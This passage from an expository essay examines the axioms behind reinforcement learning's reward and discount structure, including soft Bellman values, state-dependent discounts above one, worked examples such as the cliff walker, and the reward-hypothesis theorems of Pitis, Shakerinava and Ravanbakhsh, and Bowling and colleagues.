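The softmax policy alone doesn't imply the entropy bonus. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) characterises agents who choose by softmax but differ in how much they like large menus. In the notation used here, each agent subtracts κ ln(n)/β from the value of a menu with n options. With κ = 0 the menu has its soft value, so the three routes are worth 11. With κ = 1 they are worth about 9.4, and the agent would rather have only the best route. Both agents choose among the three routes with the same probabilities.

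We therefore can't tell how much a menu is worth by observing choices from given menus. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) makes the same point about static choice data in general. Fudenberg and Strzalecki admit that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu containing that option and several awful ones, since choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

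Value IIA rules out a penalty for menu size, because with such a penalty the loss from removing an action would depend on how many others there are. Pitis defends the axiom as a matter of coherence. Removing an action with probability p rescales the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − p) in any menu, so he argues that equal effects on choice should have equal effects on value. Someone who finds long menus tiring can reasonably reject this, and Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption.

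He offers two replacements. One requires that a small rise in an action's Q-value raise the menu's value by that rise times the action's probability. The other assumes that the agent maximises its average Q-value minus a cost that is a sum of terms, one for each action's probability. In that case IIA implies an entropy cost, as Fudenberg and colleagues had shown. Given the remaining axioms, both replacements are equivalent to the assumption they replace, so neither is weaker.

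The soft equation also fits poorly with the idea that the bonus rewards flexibility, because someone who valued the ability to deviate would want to keep it for longer. Suppose the agent must choose between two equally good jobs that start next year, and can decide now or one period later. With β = ln 2 and a discount of 0.8, the bonus is worth 1 if the agent decides now and 0.8 if it waits. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent with κ = 0 always prefers to choose early.

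### A safe and a risky action

The theorem assumes discounts below 1, although Pitis's 2019 axioms allow higher discounts for some actions. Pitis gives a single-state example of what can go wrong. A safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. Always taking the safe action is worth 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Taking the risky action n times and the safe one from then on is worth 25 − 5 × 2ⁿ, which is 15 for n = 1 and 5 for n = 2. The ordinary optimum is therefore 20, which the agent gets by always taking the safe action.

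The soft equation for this agent is

V = (1/β) ln[exp(β(10 + 0.5V)) + exp(β(−25 + 2V))]

Multiplying by β, taking exponentials and dividing by exp(βV) gives

1 = exp(β(10 − 0.5V)) + exp(β(V − 25))

The two terms on the right are the probabilities of the safe and the risky action. As V rises, the safe term falls and the risky term grows. Their sum is smallest when the risky term is half the safe one, where it equals (27/4)^(1/3) × exp(−5β/3). The sum can equal 1 only if β is at least ln(27/4)/5, about 0.382. For any lower β, the sum exceeds 1 for every V, so the equation has no solution.

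With β = 1, the soft equation has a solution at about 20.01, close to the ordinary optimum. With β = 0.3, repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side, starting from 20, gives 20.7, 21.2, 21.7 and so on without limit. A softmax policy always takes the risky action with some probability, and each time the agent takes it, the bonuses from all later choices count double. If the agent takes it more than a third of the time, the average discount exceeds 1 and these bonuses make the value grow, even though taking the risk lowers the actual return.

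Horizon continuity rules out these preferences. By the Bellman relation, the utility u of always taking the risky action must satisfy u = −25 + 2u, so u = 25. Horizon continuity then requires the utility of taking the risky action n times before switching to the safe one to approach 25 as n grows, but that utility is 25 − 5 × 2ⁿ, which falls without bound.

For finitely many states, Pitis proved in 2019 that horizon continuity makes compounded discounts shrink to zero under every stationary policy, if the policies' values vary enough across states. The 2026 paper shows that the soft equation then has exactly one solution for every positive β. With a single state, the discounts shrink to zero under every stationary policy only if every action has a discount below 1, so horizon continuity excludes the agent in the example instead of giving it a value. A designer who sets rewards and discounts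 directly, without checking the axiom, can still run into the problem.

### Near-duplicate actions

IIA is least plausible when some of the actions are almost the same. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 replies with equal Q-values, where 10 are paraphrases of one another and one says something different. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. In a smaller example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), "dog" and "cat" are equally likely answers, and adding "feline" reduces the probability of "dog" from a half to a third, even though "feline" only repeats "cat".

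Near-duplicates distort values as well as probabilities. With β = ln 2, eight interchangeable routes worth 9 each are together worth 12, so the agent prefers a state with those eight routes to one with a single route worth 11. If a designer lists the same action under eight names, the agent will give up real value to reach a state where that action is available.

A standard remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar actions. The agent first chooses a group and then an action within it, and a parameter limits how much a group's size raises its probability of being chosen. At one setting of this parameter, the 10 paraphrases count as √10, or about 3.2, separate replies, and their combined probability falls to 76%. IIA then holds only within groups, and someone has to decide which actions belong together.

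### Why would having a choice be valuable?

Pitis takes the value of choice as a premise and acknowledges that his axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable". Exploration or partial knowledge of the state can be reasons to randomise, but neither leads specifically to softmax or the entropy bonus. The axioms don't determine β either, and we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from choices.

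He sketches a possible explanation based on noise. Suppose each action's value includes an independent random shock from a Gumbel distribution, and the agent sees the shocks and takes the action with the highest total. To an observer who can't see the shocks, the agent appears to choose actions with softmax probabilities, and the expected highest total equals the soft value up to a constant. John Rust used such shocks in 1987 to model the replacement of bus engines, which led him to the soft Bellman equation decades before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it.

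If the shocks are real differences in payoff, choice is valuable because the agent learns the shocks before it acts, and each extra action is another chance of a good one. Such an agent never randomises, and it satisfies independence once the state includes the shocks. Paraphrases of one reply would presumably have similar shocks, so ten of them would be worth little more than one.

In Pitis's sketch, however, the shocks are errors in the agent's own estimates. An agent that picks whichever of the three routes has the highest estimate will expect 11 on average but receive only 9.5. On that reading, the entropy bonus measures how much the agent overestimates what it will receive.

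## Why does the discount factor vary, and can it exceed one?

Pitis's axioms give every state and action its own discount, and nothing in them makes these discounts equal. Suppose a writer lives in a town called M and can leave for the coast in any year. Staying in M forever is worth 0, leaving now is worth 100, and leaving after one more year is worth 50. Two of these plans begin with a year in M, so they give two equations for the reward and discount of that year:

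0 = R + Γ × 0  and  50 = R + Γ × 100

The solution is R = 0 and Γ = 0.5. In another town, H, the same three plans are worth 50, 80 and 77, so 50 = R + 50Γ and 77 = R + 80Γ, which gives R = 5 and Γ = 0.9.

In both towns, Γ measures how much of the advantage of leaving survives a year's delay:

Γ = (leaving in a year − staying forever) / (leaving now − staying forever)

The two discounts can also be expressed as lotteries. In M, the writer finds leaving in a year as good as a fair coin toss between leaving now and staying forever. In H, the equivalent lottery has a 90% chance of leaving now. The axioms don't require these odds to match, so a single discount for every step needs a further axiom, such as the temporal γ-indifference of Bowling and colleagues. Each lottery involves only plans that start in the same town, so the two discounts don't depend on comparisons made behind a veil of ignorance.

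Some variation in the discount only reflects the length of a step. A discount of 0.9 for a one-month step becomes about 0.28 for a one-year step. Pitis compares this to annual interest rates being larger than monthly ones. But the writer's steps all last a year, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 has to come from the writer's preferences.

### The Cliff Example

Pitis's 2019 paper opens with a case in which a fixed discount reverses a preference. A walker follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. At each step the walker can stay on the current path or jump down one level, but can never climb back up. The table gives Pitis's utilities for seven plans, and their values in an MDP with a fixed discount of 0.9 and rewards that fit the first five.

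| Plan | Utility | Value with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump down now | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle path, jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down in each of the next two steps | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, do the same after one step | 60 | 60 |
| Walk the high path forever | 50 | −30 |
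| Walk the middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The walker prefers the high path to the middle one, but the MDP ranks them the other way round. Changing the fixed discount factor γ doesn't correct this. To fit the utilities of jumping now and jumping later, the MDP must assign a reward of 70 − 80γ to each step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ to each step along the high path. Repeating a step forever multiplies its reward by 1/(1 − γ), so the middle path's value exceeds the high path's by (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ), which is 10 for every γ below 1.

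The discount differs between the paths because delaying the jump by one step lowers utility by 10 on both, but jumping beats staying by 80 on the middle path and by only 20 on the high one. With a fixed discount, equal losses from delay would imply equal advantages. The delay leaves 7/8 of the advantage on the middle path and half of it on the high one, so the discounts are 0.875 and 0.5. With these discounts and suitable rewards, all seven utilities fit the generalised Bellman relation.

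The reversal affects a choice that the walker faces, as well as the comparison of paths that start in different states, between which the walker never has to choose. From the high path, the walker can jump to the middle path and stay there. With the rewards and discounts that Pitis gives, this is worth −2, while staying on the high path is worth 50. In the MDP with a discount of 0.9, jumping is worth −20 and staying is worth −30, so jumping is better.

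### Can repeating a step make the future matter more?

A discount factor above one means that a difference between two continuations matters more before a step than after it. If the step always returns the agent to the same state, horizon continuity rules this out, as it did for the risky action with a discount factor of 2. Whether the discount factor can exceed one is harder to settle for steps that the agent can't be sure of repeating.

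Pitis writes that R. F. Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 derived almost the same recursion and concluded that no discount can exceed one. They took preferences over trajectories as basic. They also assumed that any sequence of steps counts as a trajectory, that all trajectories have utilities within fixed bounds, and that the agent prefers some trajectories to others.

Pitis presents their argument as follows. If the step (s, a) has a discount Γ above one, its reward must be zero, because otherwise the discounted rewards from repeating it forever would add up to infinity. But when the step comes before a trajectory whose utility isn't zero, each repetition multiplies that utility by Γ, so its magnitude eventually exceeds any bound.

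The argument doesn't need the claim about zero reward, but it does need the assumption that the step can be repeated any number of times. If we put n copies of the step in front of two trajectories whose utilities differ by 1, the rewards cancel and the difference becomes Γⁿ. With Γ = 1.2 and 50 copies, the difference is about 9,100.

Pitis does not allow this. He argues that an agent needs no preferences about a trajectory that no policy can produce. A chess player, for example, has no reason to evaluate a game in which White moves the same pawn to the same square on every turn, because no such game can happen. Similarly, the agent that moves between rooms A and B, with discounts of 0.4 on the way to B and 1.6 on the way back, can't take the step from B to A twice in a row, because after the first time it is in A. Every round trip has a combined discount of 0.64, so utilities stay bounded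 along every possible trajectory.

This reply doesn't cover the example in Pitis's own supplement. There, the walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half of the time. A step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, and after slipping the walker continues with a plan worth 80. The utility U of this policy satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80)

so U = 182.5. The discount multiplies the weight of the future by 1.2 at each step on the high path, but the chance of still being there halves. The average weight therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.6.

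In this case the troublesome trajectories are possible. The agent is very unlikely to stay on the high path for 50 steps and then slip, but the utility of that trajectory is enormous, and longer runs have higher utilities without limit. Anyone who insists on bounded utilities for all possible trajectories must reject the example. The Meyer-Epstein argument then still gives the weaker bound that the discounts around any loop the agent might repeat multiply to at most one, provided some choice remains after the loop. The rooms satisfy this bound, but the slippery cliff violates it.

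To allow the slippery cliff, Pitis has to accept unbounded utilities for outcomes that can occur. His axioms permit this because they concern the utilities of prospects, which are finite here. But whether they are finite depends on the environment. With the same discount of 1.2, if the walker slipped only one time in ten, the average weight would grow by a factor of 1.08 per step and the policy would have no finite discounted value.

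### When policy values exist

For processes with finitely many states, Pitis proves a general result about compounded discounts. Fix a stationary policy π, and let A be the matrix whose entry for states s and s′ is the discount in s times the probability of moving from s to s′. The entries of Aⁿ then give the average compounded discount over n steps. For the agent that moves between the two rooms, with the rows separated by a semicolon,

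A = [0, 0.4; 1.6, 0]  and  A² = [0.64, 0; 0, 0.64]

An agent that starts in room B weights rewards by 1.6, 0.64, 1.024 and 0.41 after one, two, three and four steps. Two of these weights exceed one, but the weight shrinks over each round trip. If every step has a reward of 1, moving back and forth is worth about 3.9 from room A and 7.2 from room B.

The proof compares following π forever with following π for n steps and then switching to another policy Ω. Write u(π) for the list of utilities of π from each starting state, and r for the list of its rewards. Applying the Bellman relation n times gives

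u(πₙΩ) = (I + A + … + Aⁿ⁻¹)r + Aⁿu(Ω)

where I is the identity matrix. The same formula holds for u(π), with u(π) in the place of u(Ω) at the end. Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards:

u(πₙΩ) − u(π) = Aⁿ[u(Ω) − u(π)]

By horizon continuity, the left side tends to zero, so the powers of A shrink every difference between the utilities of Ω and π to zero. If these differences span the whole space, meaning that every list of numbers is a weighted sum of them, Aⁿ itself must tend to zero. The sum I + A + A² + … then converges, and multiplying it by r gives the value of the policy.

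Pitis assumes only that the utilities u(Ω) span the space, and the Cliff Example disproves the paper's claim that their differences must then span it too. The utilities in the example span the space, but the low path is worth 100 under every policy, so every difference has a zero in that position. Giving the low path a reward of −10 and a discount of 1.1 leaves all utilities unchanged, since −10 + 1.1 × 100 = 100. The axioms still hold, but the powers of A grow without limit and the discounted rewards on the low path add up to minus infinity.

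Assuming that the differences span the space fixes the problem. In the Cliff Example, one can also choose a discount of 0.9 for the low path, because the walker has no decisions left there and the preferences don't determine the discount.

Economists arrived at a similar condition from practical models. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2019) let the discount factor depend on a process that the agent can't influence. They require the expected compounded discount factor to fall below one after some number of periods, whatever the starting point, and call this eventual discounting. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy exists, that its value satisfies the Bellman equation, and that the standard algorithms find it.

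One example comes from a model of government spending by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, in which the discount factor starts at 1.02. Each period it stays there with a probability of at most 0.82, and otherwise it drops below one permanently. The condition holds because 0.82 × 1.02 is about 0.84, which is less than one.

If high discount factors tend to come in long runs, their expected product can grow over time even when their average is below one. For one set of parameters in Stachurski and Zhang's calculations, the discount factor averages about 0.95, but the expected product eventually grows by about 0.6% per period. When the discount factor also depends on the agent's action, the theory needs a condition that covers every policy. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) extends the theory to such cases.

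### Getting the best policy right and the others wrong

A designer who prefers a fixed discount can still reproduce the best policy. Pitis proves that for every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct optimal values. Write U\*(s, a) for the utility of taking action a and then acting optimally, and U\*(s′) for the utility of acting optimally from the next state. The reward is

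R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

Adding γE[U\*(s′)] back gives U\*(s, a), so every action has its correct value when optimal behaviour follows it. Pitis calls the result the optimising MDP. The last column of the cliff table shows an example with γ = 0.9.

With γ = 0, the reward for an action is its whole utility under optimal behaviour, so an agent that looks only at the next reward acts optimally. But the designer must already have solved the problem to set those rewards, which makes the theorem less reassuring than it sounds. The same construction means that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, can in theory use a fixed discount to explain any optimal policy that fits the axioms. Someone who sees an agent act only optimally therefore can't tell whether its discount varies.

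Problems begin when the agent falls short of the optimum. Pitis relates the true shortfall of a policy to its shortfall in the optimising MDP, where v denotes values and T is the matrix of transition probabilities under π:

u\* − u(π) = (I − A)⁻¹(I − γT)(v\* − v(π))

If a policy repeats one step in one state forever, its true shortfall is therefore (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) times its shortfall in the MDP. With γ = 0.9, walking the high path forever and walking the middle path forever both fall short by 100 in the MDP. Their true shortfalls are 100 × 0.1/0.5 = 20 for the high path and 100 × 0.1/0.125 = 80 for the middle path.

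If the walker never learns to jump from the middle path to the low one, training on the rewards of the optimising MDP will lead it to leave the high path for the middle one, which is the worse of its two options. Pitis argues that this matters for general-purpose agents because they may never find the best policy. His formula shows that an agent with no shortfall in the MDP has no true shortfall either, but an agent with a smaller shortfall in the MDP than another can have a larger true shortfall.

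### Discounts as part of a task

Reinforcement learning researchers had practical reasons for letting the discount vary. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the environment from the task and gives each task its own discount γ(s, a, s′), between 0 and 1, for every transition. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because rewards after that transition don't count towards the return. The agent can therefore move straight from the goal to the start of the next episode, without an artificial final state.

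Discounts between these extremes are useful too. White tests a simulated taxi that is penalised for every step and every turn, with the penalty for turns doubled when a passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at pick-up, the taxi minimises its turns on the way to the passenger, ends up facing the wrong way, and gets a total reward of −8 on one trip. With a discount of 0.1, it takes some account of what happens after pick-up, approaches from a better direction, and gets −7.7.

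Pitis presents his axioms as justifying a slight generalisation of this approach, since they allow discounts above one. However, his discount doesn't depend on the next state, as White's does, and such dependence conflicts with dynamic consistency as Pitis states it. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, with a discount of 0.9, or state Y, with a discount of 0.1.

| | Value in X | Value in Y | Average just after the action | Discounted average before the action |
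|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Π | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Plan Ω | 0 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The agent prefers Π before the action and Ω just after it. Haskell's version of dynamic consistency still holds, because a plan that is at least as good in both states is also at least as good beforehand. A designer can satisfy Pitis's version by recording the last transition in the state and multiplying the utilities there by that transition's discount. Both averages are then 4.5 for Π and 1 for Ω. If the discount is 0, the agent arrives in a state where it is indifferent to everything that follows, which reasonably describes a finished task.

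### No discounting at all

Some decision-makers want a discount factor of exactly one at every step. If the rewards are the welfare of future generations, for example, any smaller factor favours people who live earlier. But with a factor of one, the total reward of a policy is usually infinite, so the ordinary Bellman equation can't rank policies.

Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, takes the rewards as given and studies preferences over streams of expected rewards. He assumes that raising a reward improves a stream and that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference. He also assumes that the ranking of two streams stays the same if we put the same reward in front of both, as in Koopmans's stationarity, or add the same stream to both. To link finite and infinite horizons, he assumes that if one stream is better than another whenever we cut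 both off at a sufficiently late date, it is at least as good overall.

Jonsson illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two streams:

u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …)  and  v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)

The running total of u minus that of v alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, each stream is ahead half of the time and neither overtakes the other permanently. The average reward per period is too coarse to rank them, because it is 1 for both streams even if c is a million. The average overtaking criterion, which Veinott introduced in 1966, averages u's lead over v across time. That average is 1 − c, so u is better if c is less than 1.

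Jonsson proves that if a stationary policy is best among stationary policies under his axioms, it is also best among them by average overtaking. With two more axioms, completeness and continuity for streams, average overtaking is the only possible ranking of the streams that stationary policies generate.

A different set of axioms gives the same ranking and leads to a recursion without discounting. One of these axioms is a compensation principle, under which receiving a stream's average reward for one period exactly offsets delaying the stream by that period. The machine's owner earns an average of 7.6 per period by replacing every worn machine, so an owner who doesn't discount would accept a one-period shutdown for a payment of 7.6. Putting a reward c in front of a stream therefore changes its relative value by c minus the average. The recursion multiplies the continuation value by one,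 and subtracting the average keeps the total finite.

These preferences fall outside Pitis's theory because they violate von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity. For example, a lottery that pays 1 in every period with probability q, and otherwise nothing, has an expected reward of q per period, which eventually adds up to more than a single payment of 1. The lottery is therefore preferred to the single payment for every positive q, whereas continuity requires the single payment to be preferred for some positive q. No single number can represent the value of each stream, because any gain in the long-run average outweighs every one-off payment.

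### Combining objectives with different discounts

An agent may serve several objectives, each with its own fixed discount. Pitis showed in 2023 that when these discounts differ, no combined discount can accommodate them, even one that varies with state and action. The agent that works and plays is one example.

He starts from a theorem of John Harsanyi. Suppose that each objective and their combination satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the combination ranks two prospects equally whenever every objective does. Then the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. For two objectives, call the weights w₁ and w₂, and call the discounts after some action γ₁ and γ₂.

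Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which each objective favours plan Π over plan Ω just after the action. The combined advantage of Π at that point is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. Before the action, each objective's advantage shrinks by its own discount, and the rewards cancel, so the combined advantage is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. If the combination has a Bellman relation with discount γ, then

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

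For two plans that have equal value under the first objective but not the second, D₁ = 0 and the equation gives γ = γ₂. For two plans that have equal value under the second objective but not the first, it gives γ = γ₁. Both equations can hold only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

The argument uses the same weights before and after the action. Pitis avoids the contradiction by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount after every step. The combined rewards then depend on history too, even though each objective's rewards depend only on the current state and action.

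For the agent that works and plays, with a combined discount of 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3. The reward for play is 0.5 on the first day, 0.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.28, on the second, and about 0.15 on the third. Play is better than work only on the first day, so the best plan is to play exactly once. The original process has only one state, so no reward defined on it can fall over time.

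The agent can keep one running number for each objective instead of remembering its complete history. This number is the product of that objective's discounts so far divided by the product of the combined discounts. Adding these numbers to the state makes the rewards depend only on the current state and action again.

With this kind of consistency, the first day's preferences determine the plan for all later days. Pitis thinks this is hard to defend if the days stand for different generations, or if the agent's tastes change. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which averages the weights carried over from the past, with share η, and the weights the agent would start with today, with share 1 − η. With η = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and with η = 0 it ignores its earlier plans.

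He tries this on an agent whose tastes shift over the first ten days from ordinary play to occasional play. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days and then on every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. With η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 days and then plays on every tenth day, which is worth 3.163. Full consistency is worth 3.2, so with η = 0.95 the first day's agent loses only about 1% by letting its successors play occasionally.

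## Do axioms on trajectories give the same equation?

Pitis's agent ranks prospects, which include a policy and all the chance events still to come. Other theorists start from preferences over trajectories, which are records of what happened, and leave policies out. They reach nearly the same recursion with a shorter proof, partly because the way they describe lotteries already makes the agent indifferent to timing.

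### A reward and a multiplier for each transition

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe the past and future as finite trajectories. Each trajectory is a chain of transitions (s, a, s′), where s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. The agent's preferences over lotteries on trajectories satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. Under these axioms alone, the utility of a trajectory need not be related to the utilities of its parts.

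One further axiom, memorylessness, connects them. Write τ·L for the lottery in which the trajectory τ happens first and the lottery L follows. For every τ that ends in state s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The past may affect how good the future is, but not how the agent ranks possible futures.

Suppose a diner values a plate of pasta at 9 and a steak at 10, and has these utilities for meals with a starter:

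| Starter | On its own | Followed by pasta | Followed by steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Pâté | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The diner prefers steak to pasta after either starter, as memorylessness requires. The pâté is the better starter but spoils the appetite, so it halves the value of whatever follows.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences always have this structure. Every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

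u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

for every trajectory τ that can follow it. In the example, soup has a reward of 4 and a multiplier of 1, and pâté has a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 0.5.

To prove this, choose the utility function u that gives the empty trajectory a utility of 0. Fix a transition t, let L be any lottery over trajectories that start where t ends, and write t·L for L with t in front. By memorylessness, u(L) and u(t·L) rank all such lotteries in the same way. Under both, the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts, so the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem makes one a positive affine function of the other. This gives u(t·L) = r + m·u(L) with m positive. If L is the empty trajectory, this becomes u(t) = r, so the reward is the utility of the transition on its own.

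The proof relies on u(t·L) being an average, which follows from the definition of t·L. If L gives τ with probability p and otherwise τ′, then t·L gives t·τ with probability p and otherwise t·τ′. Tossing the coin before t therefore gives the same lottery as tossing it after t, so the traveller who cared when the draw for a hotel room took place can't express that preference here.

Averaging over next states turns the formula into a Bellman equation for a policy that takes action a and continues with Π:

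V(s, aΠ) = E[r(s, a, s′) + m(s, a, s′)V(s′, Π)]

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard Pitis's theorem as equivalent to theirs, but their equation is more general because its multiplier may depend on the next state and so must stay inside the expectation. Such multipliers, like White's discounts, can violate Pitis's dynamic consistency. They still satisfy memorylessness, because that axiom applies only to comparisons of futures made once the next state is known.

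The theorem covers only finite trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its ever longer initial segments, and assume that this limit exists. They argue that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Their proof constructs a policy that takes, in each state, the first action of a policy that is optimal from that state. A policy constructed this way can fail to be optimal, as in the example of the undiscounted agent that keeps waiting and never collects its prize. The proof therefore needs a further condition, such as Pitis's horizon continuity, or a more careful choice among optimal policies.

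### Additive utility and goals that ignore the path

Most reinforcement learning problems use sums of rewards, so every multiplier is 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain this from a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ end in the same state, from which L and M start. For all lotteries N and K and every probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same comparison holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which τ₂ is empty and N equals K.

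Additivity rules out the diner's preferences. An even chance of steak or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or steak. By additivity, the diner must remain indifferent if pâté comes before the steak in the first lottery and before nothing in the second. But the first lottery is then an even chance of the two-course meal or nothing, which the diner values at 5, and the second is an even chance of pâté alone or steak alone, which the diner values at 7.5. In general, the two lotteries have equal value only if r + m·u(τ) = r + u(τ), so the multiplier m must be 1 whenever u(τ) isn't zero.

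Additivity also makes it safe to optimise each part of a trajectory separately. The diner can't choose each course separately, because they prefer pâté to soup as a starter and steak to pasta as a main course, but prefer soup and pasta to pâté and steak as a meal.

A multiplier of 1 is compatible with the usual discount factor, because a chance that the process stops can have the same effect as discounting. If the machine's owner doesn't discount but has a 20% chance of going out of business after each period, the expected continuation value is 0.8 times what it would be if the business were certain to survive. The values of a good machine and a worn one are still 40 and 30.

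The strongest of their axioms, path-obliviousness, is for goals that depend only on where one ends up. It allows the same kind of replacement in a comparison, but the new trajectories need to match the old ones only in their final states. Any two trajectories with the same start and end are then equally good, so one can choose a starting state s₀ from which every state is reachable and define the potential φ(s) as the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s. By additivity,

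u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

for every trajectory from s to s′. A trip that ends where it began is worth nothing. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, and contrast it with gymnastics and diving, where how one gets to the end matters.

### The discount as a ratio of preferences

Bowling and colleagues build the discount into an axiom directly. They apply the VNM axioms to lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observation-action pairs, and use the fact that preferences over lotteries can express ratios of utility differences. Suppose that putting a transition t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ. Written as a preference, this is

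[1/(1 + γ)](t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ)](t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]A

where ∼ means indifference. The axiom of temporal γ-indifference requires this for all lotteries A and B and every transition t, with a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. When γ(t) = 1, each lottery gives A or B with equal probability, and t comes first in only one of the two cases. The agent doesn't mind which of them t delays.

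Their Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when some utility function with u = 0 for the empty history represents them through expectations and satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof takes only a few lines. Let A be a history h, and let B be the empty history. Taking utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

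and r(t) is defined as u(t). Conversely, if the recursion holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

Here a transition doesn't include the next observation. If the observations are the states of an MDP, the discount therefore depends only on the state and action, as in Pitis's relation.

The axiom already contains the multiplier, so it assumes much of its conclusion. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness can replace it. If γ(t) may exceed 1, the two axioms are equivalent for agents that satisfy the VNM axioms. The recursion preserves rankings when γ(t) is positive, and memorylessness implies the recursion by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's argument. The upper bound of 1 is therefore a separate assumption.

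Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for γ(t) ≥ 0, but their proof requires γ(t) > 0. With γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent to everything after t, but memorylessness requires it to keep its earlier preferences. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) solve this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* by letting an event either preserve all rankings of what follows or make the agent indifferent to all of it, in which case the event ends the task.

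### Recovering the numbers from a few answers

A small example shows how to find r and γ from preferences. Someone spends each day of a holiday either by the sea or on a coach. Of the five histories below, two days by the sea is the best and two days on a coach is the worst. For each of the other three, we ask what chance of getting the best history, and otherwise the worst, would be just as good as that history. The answer for no holiday, which is the empty history, is 0.25. We subtract this from every number so that the empty history has utility 0.

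| History | Equivalent chance of the best history | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Two days by the sea | 1 | 0.75 |
| One day by the sea | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No holiday | 0.25 | 0 |
| One day on a coach | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Two days on a coach | 0 | −0.25 |

The reward for a day by the sea is 0.5. Two such days are worth 0.5 + γ × 0.5 = 0.75, so γ = 0.5. The reward for a day on a coach is −0.2. Two of those days are worth −0.2 − 0.2γ = −0.25, so γ = 0.25.

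The three answers thus determine two rewards and two discounts, up to the unit of utility. These values predict that a day by the sea followed by a day on a coach is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4, which corresponds to a 65% chance of the best history. If the person gives a different answer, no rewards and discounts of this form can describe their preferences.

Bowling and colleagues' algorithm likewise compares each transition, and each transition done twice, with the best and worst of these histories, so the number of questions grows with the number of transitions, not the far larger number of possible histories. But the method can't find the discount of a transition with zero reward, because doing that transition twice has zero utility for every γ. Finding it requires putting the transition before another history with nonzero utility.

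### Which goals have a reward?

These theorems give a conditional answer to whether Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is a deterministic policy, because one can reward the prescribed action in each state and penalise all others. It becomes restrictive when a goal ranks many possible behaviours.

Suppose a walker wants to see both banks of a river and doesn't mind which comes first. After going out along the north bank, the walker prefers to return along the south bank, and vice versa. Positive multipliers would keep the ranking of return routes the same whichever way the walker went out, and a multiplier of zero would make the walker indifferent between them, so no reward on the original states can express this goal. Bowling and colleagues trace an abstract version of this example, due to Abel and colleagues,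 to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Recording the outward route in the state solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to come from a designer whose record contains more than the agent's own observations.

Bowling and colleagues also need a rule for policies that run forever, since their histories are finite. To compare two policies, they cut both off after n steps and compare the resulting lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as the other if its lottery is at least as good for every n beyond some point. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe this rule as one natural choice among several.

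The rule covers long-run averages as well as discounted sums. Without discounting, the running total of a policy with a higher average reward eventually stays ahead. If two policies have equal averages, the rule ranks the one with a lasting advantage in the running total higher, so it doesn't describe an owner who cares only about the average.

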